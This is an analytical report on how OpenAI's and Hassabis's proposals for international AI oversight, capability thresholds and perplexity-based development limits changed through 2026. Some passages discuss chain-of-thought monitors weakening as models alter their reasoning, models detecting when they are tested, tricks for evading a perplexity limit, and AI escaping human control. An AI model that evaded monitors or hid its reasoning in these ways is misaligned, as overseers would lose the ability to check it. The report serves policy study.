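- A model is **Critical** if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

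OpenAI designed these levels to warn of "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

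There is a good case that this met Altman's condition. If a model can break into many critical systems without help, the damage could easily cross borders, because power companies, hospitals and banks in different countries use much of the same software. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fairly describes significant global harm. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber tools to a small group of testers, but that does not affect the result, because Altman's test was whether a model was "technically capable" of the harm, even if nobody was going to use it that way.

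The case against starts from Altman's examples of bioweapons and recursive self-improvement. He spoke of a serious possibility of "significant loss of human life" and did not mention cyberattacks, which may cost a great deal of money without killing anyone. No public evidence shows that a model can design and deploy a bioweapon by itself, and in September 2026 OpenAI still described recursive self-improvement as a potential development. Attackers would also have to obtain the model and use it before defenders fixed the flaws. The break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026 was serious, but it was an attack on a single company.

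On balance, AI had met Altman's general condition by September 2026, if OpenAI classified Astra correctly. The condition covered systems that *could* cause significant global harm, and a system that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical could do so. There is no evidence that AI had matched either of his specific examples. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The Critical label brings restrictions that cost OpenAI money, which makes it more believable, but it also advertises how powerful the product is.

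Altman's timing was sound, since only 28 months separated the podcast from the Critical classification. But he and OpenAI said less about an international agency during the first half of that period.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, covered systems that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. It required developers to test for catastrophic risks before release and to be able to shut down a dangerous system.

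OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August to oppose it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter and gave three main reasons:

- *National security.* Federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and states would compete with them for the few people who understand these risks.
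- *Competition.* A single federal framework, in place of a patchwork of state laws, would help the United States keep its lead over countries like China and shape global standards.
- *California's economy.* The bill might drive engineers and companies out of the state.

Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI did object to having state bodies enforce safety plans. It did not say that the required tests were useless or too hard. Wiener's office also pointed to two prominent national security experts who supported the bill, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's position in their own letter, according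 to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The bill was closer to Altman's podcast proposal than one might expect from the opposition to it. Both called for safety tests on the most powerful models and used a cost threshold to exempt small developers. Altman's lower figure was $10 billion for a computer, while the bill's was $100 million for training a model. At Epoch's rates, three months on a $10 billion computer would cost about $560 million, which is about six times the bill's figure rather than a hundred times.

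The letter does not mention an international agency, although it had an obvious place to do so where it mentions international agreements, including the declarations on AI safety that governments had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had given up on the agency, because the letter was about a state bill, and Altman had expressed the same worry about state laws in the interview in which he asked for an agency.

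### The Senate hearing of May 2025

In May 2025, Altman objected to mandatory government approval before release. This reversed his 2023 position on licensing and fits badly with the aircraft comparison he made on the podcast, because an aircraft cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. The two positions could be compatible if he wants an agency that tests models but cannot block their release, or if he wants approval only for models much more dangerous than those of 2025. An agency that could not block releases would be much weaker than the one in OpenAI's 2023 post, which could restrict deployment.

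The objection left the international agency unmentioned, but it makes it harder to see what power he would have given one.

### The recommendations of November 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025) is more revealing because, like the 2023 post, it addresses how governments should deal with superintelligence. It describes two possible futures and recommends a different approach for each.

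OpenAI thought ordinary policy would be enough if AI developed like earlier technologies and society had time to adapt. For that case, it wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and on nearly all uses of AI with roughly the capabilities of the time, and it again rejected separate rules in fifty states. Its 2023 post had similarly exempted the systems of that time, so the level of AI that OpenAI considered safe to leave alone had risen with its products. Three months after restating this position, OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating.

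In the other future, superintelligence arrives and spreads at unprecedented speed. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much about this. It said developers would "probably need to work closely" with the executive branches and related agencies of several countries, such as their AI safety institutes. This work would focus mainly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. It raised the possibility that the field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement, and it wanted the leading developers to agree on shared safety principles. But it did not propose a new agency, a cost threshold or a right of inspection.

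OpenAI had therefore dropped the idea of an agency by November 2025. It deferred close coordination between governments until superintelligence seemed to be arriving quickly. This new condition cannot be tested, because OpenAI did not say how fast would be too fast. Altman was still emphasising national institutes when Astra came out. He said working closely with those in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

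### Why the agency disappeared

A cynical explanation is that OpenAI supports rules that affect nobody yet and opposes rules that would soon affect it. The timing fits fairly well. In August 2024, when Altman suggested a $10 billion threshold, it covered nobody. The largest AI data centre then had capacity equal to about 80,000 H100 chips, worth roughly $3.7 billion at Colossus 1's cost per H100-equivalent. SB 1047 could have applied to OpenAI's next models, and OpenAI opposed it. By late 2025 the company had announced six Stargate sites at an average of more than $65 billion each, so a $10 billion threshold would have covered OpenAI's own computers, and the November recommendations do not include one.

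Politics had also changed. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 had praised President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the next day Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate. OpenAI needed the new administration's goodwill and had little to gain from proposing an international inspection agency.

OpenAI's stated reasons explain part of the record better than self-interest does. Altman had objected to state-by-state rules on the podcast before the letter, in the same answer as his call for an agency. Wanting federal experts rather than state officials to handle the risk of biological weapons is also reasonable. OpenAI also suggested that the whole field might need to slow down, which a company interested only in avoiding limits would be unlikely to do.

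But those reasons do not explain why OpenAI stopped mentioning the agency. The argument for federal rules is that some risks are too large for one state to manage, and by the same logic global risks need a global body. Competition with China is a good reason to avoid rules that bind only American companies, but not to avoid an agency that inspects both countries. OpenAI could have argued that China would never agree to inspections, or that an agency would take too long to set up, but it made neither argument in the letter or the recommendations. Commercial and political pressure is therefore the more likely explanation, though the evidence for it is mostly timing. Altman was calling for an international agency again in 2026.

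## OpenAI's return to an international agency and shared limits in 2026

On 19 February 2026, Altman told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly when circumstances changed. Three months earlier, OpenAI had left such an agency out of its recommendations on superintelligence. Altman named no threshold for the agency, and he was more tentative than in 2023, when he and his co-founders thought the world would probably need one eventually.

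Over the following months OpenAI wrote a good deal about when AI development should slow down, and in November it proposed a way to measure how close that point was. It said much less about who would enforce a limit.

### From New Delhi to the Security Council

In June the press reported that OpenAI was calling for a global body. That month OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of its aims that TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* attributes to Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted powerful systems to remain "subject to human control" and power to be widely spread, but neither aim is a condition for creating an institution. It is unclear whether the press report drew on this statement, so the June call is treated here only as the press's paraphrase.

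OpenAI's *Our principles* comes closer to setting a condition. The company expected periods when it would have to work with governments, "international agencies" and other developers to sufficiently solve serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". It did not name the agencies or say what would start such a period.

In an essay in early September, Pachocki argued more urgently that the scaling of AI systems "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" (quoted in Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*). Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki thought companies' voluntary safety policies might have to become mandatory standards, involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Confidence is a poor trigger for limits, though, because nobody outside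 a company can measure it and competition gives the company reasons to feel confident.

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, turned this into a policy programme in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If a company could meet those bars only by slowing down, he wanted safety to come first. He wanted the United States to set credible standards at home and then promote "compatible international standards", but he did not propose an international agency. This arrangement is weaker than the IAEA's because each country can check its own companies instead of admitting an agency's inspectors.

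Lehane also announced that OpenAI was backing four California bills, one of which would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and he said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", although the company had never said in advance what level of capability would change its position on regulation. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047 partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but it now hoped that states would converge on common safeguards for Congress to adopt later.

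In a post covered on 22 September by Business Today (*OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*), OpenAI argued that international standards would prevent fragmented national rules and help countries with less technical capacity. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

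The idea of an agency came up again in October, when The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman had favoured a body like the IAEA over two alternatives at an OpenAI staff meeting. This second-hand account is some evidence of which institution he preferred, but not of when he thought it should start work.

### Recursive self-improvement as a condition

Most of these statements express concern about recursive self-improvement, which Altman had used as an example on the All-In podcast in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI gave it as the main reason for international standards. Lehane defined the fully autonomous form as one in which "AI systems independently drive successive generations of increasingly capable AI". He wrote that this was not happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

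OpenAI says recursive self-improvement is not happening, since its researchers still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. AI helps with much of the work in between. In a June 2025 blog post quoted in International Business Times' *'The Takeoff Has Started'* (2025), Altman called that kind of help "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

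The best evidence about how far the process had gone is OpenAI's announcement, in early September, that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI backed the claim with figures on how its own staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with some independence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the main ones:

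- By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- Agents logged 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work. In June their total had still been below the human one.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

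These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers had handed a large amount of work to agents. They are weaker evidence that research had become faster, because they measure inputs, and an agent can run for three days without producing anything useful. OpenAI noted that the number of experiments rose as both available computing power and use of its coding agent increased, so the agents may explain only part of the rise.

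The claim also falls well short of self-improvement. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. People were therefore still directing the research. Lehane similarly called the result "evidence of the direction of travel".

There is similar evidence from Anthropic. METR, which had extensive access to the company's staff and records, concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, reports both, along with sceptics' replies that METR's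 public report was heavily redacted and that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster than its capabilities.

On this evidence, AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, but fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived. Using full autonomy as the trigger for oversight has a serious flaw, because a company could automate nearly everything, keep one manager to approve each new model, and still truthfully deny that its systems were improving themselves independently. The same OpenAI employee sees this danger and wants people to stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". To apply that test, an inspector would have to judge whether the manager understood what she was approving.

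OpenAI's position in 2026 also allows AI to go further than Altman's did in 2024. On the podcast, he wanted international testing for any model with a reasonable chance of being capable of recursive self-improvement. The company's reassurance in 2026 was that the full process was not yet happening, which could remain true for months after a model became capable of it.

### How perplexity works

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity. This avoids having to decide how much of the research AI is doing. He reasoned that improvements will make a model better at predicting text, and so lower its perplexity, whether people or machines come up with them.

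A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers call the result a *base model*. To find its perplexity, they give it text that it has not seen, and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

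perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Raising e to the power of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1, for a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

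Yet the scores OpenAI published are all below 1 because they are *log*-perplexities, which can fall as far as 0. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average before the last step (1.39 in the example). The conversions to true perplexity in this table assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

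| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | about 50% |

Pachocki described what models could do at different scores. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use *chain-of-thought* reasoning well, working through a problem in writing before answering. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he called transformative capabilities in mathematics and in cybersecurity, where it had rated Astra Critical. The company had been giving its models unsolved math problems for over a year. When it moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions its mathematicians had long thought about began arriving one after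 another in a single Slack thread.

He feared that the same could happen in AI research itself. Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. A model good enough to find them might, "as soon as 2027", set off what The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes as an avalanche of advances in pretraining.

OpenAI's log-perplexity scores had already started to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need about three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

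The newer line is based on only a few models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI made the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out text to test on. Even if the acceleration is real, it does not prove that AI was improving itself. OpenAI attributed it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing and only partly to automation, though it said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

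### The proposed limit

Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure to restrain themselves. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". The plan has several steps:

1. Developers agree on how to measure perplexity and publish their scores.
2. They agree on a first limit and stop training models that would score below it.
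3. They work on monitoring until they reach the agreed milestone.
4. They go past the first limit and stop at the next one, which has a milestone of its own.

His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something its developer would not want. Developers rely on these monitors, but Pachocki had warned in September that they were becoming less reliable as models got better at altering their own reasoning. He expected other checks to get worse too, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

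On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, broadened the proposal's purpose. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, might escape people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

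Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to use it alongside other evaluations. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because perplexity, unlike an IQ score, has no human reference point. No one can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model is slightly or vastly smarter than the people supervising it. A limit relative to people would need another measurement, which OpenAI has not named.

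The proposal also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Pachocki "didn't specify what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Constantin found the same gap in the 30 November post, which also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that did not comply. Altman thought that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September. The laboratories were already planning a standards authority that could check compliance, but OpenAI did not assign the job to anyone.

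The missing value is probably the easiest gap to fill. OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, so a cautious developer could stop at 0.70. Developers would then know fairly precisely when they had to stop, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on when they could start again, because somebody would have to judge whether a research result was good enough to count as "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors". By then, every company in the agreement would have an expensive computer waiting to be used and a strong interest in a lenient judgment.

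A company that stops alone also falls behind its rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Shared limits are meant to solve this problem, but without a verifier, each company would still have to trust the others' claims that they were complying.

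### Does perplexity measure the right thing?

A perplexity limit avoids one problem with OpenAI's earlier proposals. Lawmakers would not have to keep adjusting it for better algorithms, as they would a compute threshold, because a more efficient algorithm produces a better score for the same compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity. He was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. Perplexity is also closer to the IAEA's kilogram than a dangerous-capability test is, because two competent teams with the same base model and the same text should get the same number.

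They do need the same text. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own internal code, which other companies do not normally have. Code is repetitive, so scores on it tend to be lower than scores on ordinary prose. A model trained heavily on code might do very well on this test and still be mediocre at biology. International limits would need a broader set of texts, and an independent party would have to keep them secret.

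The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its perplexity. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The second model scores far better, although its prediction is no better. Lambert therefore warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* against comparing perplexities across different vocabularies.

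Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested a fairly simple remedy after Pachocki's essay appeared. Developers can report *bits per byte*, which divides the model's total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes rather than by the number of tokens. In the example, both models have four bits of uncertainty about the same word, so they would get the same score.

*Contamination*, which happens when test text gets into the training data, makes a model look better than it is on most tests, so developers have some reason to overlook it. Under a perplexity limit, however, it would make a model seem closer to the limit than it really was, so developers would want to avoid it and would have a reason to make their models look worse.

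Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to evade a perplexity limit. A developer could build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z in it. Anyone would notice this trick, but there are subtler ones, such as dividing text into tokens in an odd way or training the model to do something other than predict the next token. They think auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. On the podcast, Altman had called roughly this kind of inspection crazy.

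The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the base model. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to solve problems, write software and act as a useful assistant. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from this later stage and from letting models reason at length before they answer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

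That may not be true of the next few years, because pretraining has started to improve quickly again. But Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even smarter ones despite a perplexity limit. If they are right, the limit might not prevent the recursive self-improvement that OpenAI most wants to control.

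A limit could also create a later risk. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while it was in force, and a company that later broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Larsen and his co-authors call this an *overhang* and would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still support the proposal as it stands because it would gain time and give developers a standard they could improve.

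### Pachocki's replies

Pachocki anticipated several of these objections, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes at length. He believed developers could find methods of comparison that worked across companies once they had agreed to be transparent. This is a reasonable hope, and bits per byte is one such method.

He also accepted that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, but argued that a better score leads to entirely new abilities, even if nobody can predict which ones. The record he published only partly supports this claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Almost everything about AI models has improved together over these years, so it is hard to tell how much of their new mathematical ability came from better pretraining.

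Pachocki's weakest reply was on reasoning. He agreed that chain-of-thought reasoning "leads to a drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity, and his proposal's only remedy is to base limits on "other measurements" as well. Those would presumably include tests of what a finished model can do. Such tests would bring back the difficulty of agreeing on tasks, tools and pass marks, which using perplexity was supposed to avoid.

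He also acknowledged that no model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low the score can go. He expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but about a sixth if it is 0.30. Developers choosing a series of limits therefore could not tell whether equal steps in the score were equally safe.

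### How other laboratories responded

Microsoft soon joined in. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman put this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because both divide text into tokens the same way. He also promised that Microsoft would publish its progress on a shared test. The test of MAI-2 Base showed that two companies can compare their models without handing them over, though Microsoft measured and reported its own result. Microsoft also risked fairly little by publishing, because a limit at 0.70 would stop OpenAI long before it stopped Microsoft.

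PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, since a model can become very good at predicting text that contains mistakes.

Anthropic's reply took longer. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi expected securities law to keep it from publishing its scores before 14 December. Anthropic had also told investors in a filing that its chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". On 30 November, however, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei announced Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its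 security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

The waiting period is a much weaker restraint than a perplexity limit, but it has a definite length and applies when one model helps to build the next, the step that worries both companies. Anthropic also adopted it unilaterally.

Four days later Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit that a complete system would have to address, and he stressed that it does not capture reinforcement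 learning. He agreed with OpenAI that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

By early December three developers had published scores, but none had committed to a numerical limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs too.

### What OpenAI kept from 2023 and what it replaced

Only Altman's remarks repeated the 2023 post's proposal for an agency. He made them in New Delhi and, if The Information's sources are right, at the October staff meeting. Nobody has reported that he named a threshold on either occasion. The September and November documents contain more definite conditions, but they focus on standards and limits. Pachocki offered the beginnings of a threshold but did not tie it to an agency.

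OpenAI also kept the idea of moving in steps. In September Lehane described much the same path as the 2023 post, from voluntary industry standards to American law and then to compatible rules abroad, and he again exempted start-ups and small developers. Altman still wanted the public to make the largest decisions. The 2023 post had called for people to set the bounds for AI systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, and in November 2026 Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

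The limit on progress returned in a different form. The 2023 version capped annual growth, which would have slowed progress without stopping it. Pachocki's plan would let pretraining advance at any speed until it reached the limit, then require it to stop until monitoring caught up. Which plan is stricter depends on how long monitoring takes to catch up.

In 2026 OpenAI replaced its 2023 measure, "capability (or resources like compute)", with perplexity, supplemented by other tests. This is progress towards a threshold that an inspector could check, although OpenAI has not yet given a number. OpenAI also changed the condition for limits. Its 2023 post tied oversight to the approach of superintelligence, whereas the first limit of 2026 depends on whether people can still monitor what their models are doing, a problem developers already face with existing models.

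OpenAI also changed who would act first. In 2023 it expected companies to take some voluntary steps, but it expected governments or the new agency to back any limit on the growth of frontier models. In November 2026 it asked the laboratories to agree on such a limit themselves. They can do that much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, which matters if Pachocki is right about 2027. But the companies that would have to stop would also choose the limit, measure their own models and decide when they had done enough to continue.

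## Hassabis's three world institutions and his 2026 standards body

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that became Google DeepMind, and ran it until August 2026. Altman wanted one international agency, whereas Hassabis has described three institutions: one to build AGI, one to watch for dangerous projects and one to decide how people should use the technology. He said the world would need them as AGI approached, but gave no compute figure. In a July 2026 essay, he wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away, but the body he proposed was American and funded mostly by AI companies.

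### A laboratory, an inspectorate and a forum

Hassabis gave an early version of the scheme in an interview that the Guardian published on 24 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and publishes reports. Later he hoped for an AI safety research body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of very large machines. He also hoped for perhaps "one day" an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. He did not name any event that should prompt the move from one step to the next.

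By February 2025 the climate panel had gone and the scheme had three parts:

- In a "CERN for AGI", leading researchers from many countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI and try to make them safe.
- A body like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them.
- Through a body like the United Nations, many countries would have a say in how people use and deploy the resulting systems.

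The first institution had changed a good deal since 2023, from a joint laboratory for safety research to one for AGI itself. A safety laboratory could work alongside competing companies, but an AGI laboratory would have to take over the final stage of development from them, or at least persuade them to pool their work. It also needs the second institution, because if the best researchers slow down and cooperate, a company or country outside the project could overtake them, and somebody has to be able to detect this.

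Hassabis was clearest about when the laboratory was needed. He has spoken of the "final few years" before AGI, and in January 2026 of the "threshold moment" of its arrival. He gave no separate condition for the other two bodies, but he wanted the monitor to accompany the laboratory, so it would presumably be needed at the same time. He also gave no coverage threshold. An inspector would need to know what makes a project unsafe, and he suggested no amount of compute, test score or kind of behaviour for deciding this.

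### The conditional pause

Hassabis made the remark about a threshold moment in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought he would. He had long hoped that researchers would collaborate on the final steps, together with philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he thought a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and he admitted that international cooperation was difficult at the time.

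This is a weak commitment, because Google would not have to do anything until everybody else had agreed. It does show that Hassabis's objection to a pause was that others would carry on. He did not argue that a pause was unnecessary or that AGI was too far off to justify one.

### His definition of AGI and his estimates of when it will arrive

Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". This is a demanding standard, because a system that did nearly all office work better than people would still fail if it lacked one important human ability, such as forming an original scientific theory. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he suggested tests of such abilities, such as whether an AI that knew only the physics of about 1900 could come up with relativity, as Einstein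 did, or whether an AI could invent a game as deep as Go. These tests make the definition more concrete, but no institution has adopted them as pass marks.

His public estimates of when AGI will arrive have been fairly steady. Those below come from a Wall Street Journal event, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Davos and the July essay. The last column is calculated by counting "a few" as two to four.

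| Date | Hassabis's estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years away, maybe within a decade | 2025 to 2033 |
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | By 2034 |
| April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by 2030 |
| July 2026 | "Probably only a few short years away" | 2028 to 2030 |

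Hassabis has become more confident about when AGI will arrive, and he does not seem to have kept pushing the date back. "A few years" was the early end of his range in 2023 and his main estimate by 2026. Part of his reasoning is that larger systems keep getting better. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that the returns from adding computing power were "still very substantial", though somewhat smaller than in the early days of language models.

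### Why nearness depends on a forecast

Hassabis's trigger depends on a future event, whereas most triggers in earlier sections take effect after something has happened, such as a company building a $10 billion computer. The joint laboratory is due a few years before AGI. If "a few" means three, it should open in 2027 if AGI arrives in 2030, or in 2037 if AGI arrives in 2040. Nobody can know which date is correct until AGI exists, and by then it would be too late for the laboratory to serve its purpose.

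Governments could work with probabilities instead. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving over roughly the next five years. Suppose the risk is the same in each year that AGI has not yet arrived. The chance of AGI within three years is then:

1 − 0.5^(3/5) ≈ 34%

Hassabis has not said how likely AGI has to be before governments should start. Given the same forecast, a government willing to act on a one-in-four chance would start at once, while one that wanted even odds would wait.

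They would also have to allow time to build an institution. The IAEA's Statute came into force more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. An agency that took as long, starting from Hassabis's essay, would open in about March 2030, when he thought there was an even chance that AGI would already be here or arrive within the year. A trigger set at the final few years before AGI is therefore too late to start negotiations, although it may be about right for the agency to start work.

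Unlike a harm trigger, a trigger based on nearness to AGI can take effect before the damage, and it covers dangers that nobody has thought to list. But it gives forecasters a great deal of influence, and the best-informed ones work for companies that are trying to build AGI. They have reasons to say AGI is close when they are raising money or hiring, and not quite close enough when somebody proposes strict controls.

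By Hassabis's own reasoning, the time for the three institutions had come by July 2026, because the "few short years" in his essay are nearly the same as the "final few years" in his scheme. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can reject that conclusion without disputing any fact about existing models, so the trigger doesn't work as a public test. It is still reasonably clear about what Hassabis himself should want.

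### The proposal of July 2026

Hassabis told leaders at the G7 summit in June that he wanted a US-led standards body working closely with "the international democratic community", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). His framework essay, published on 14 July, explained how such a body might work.

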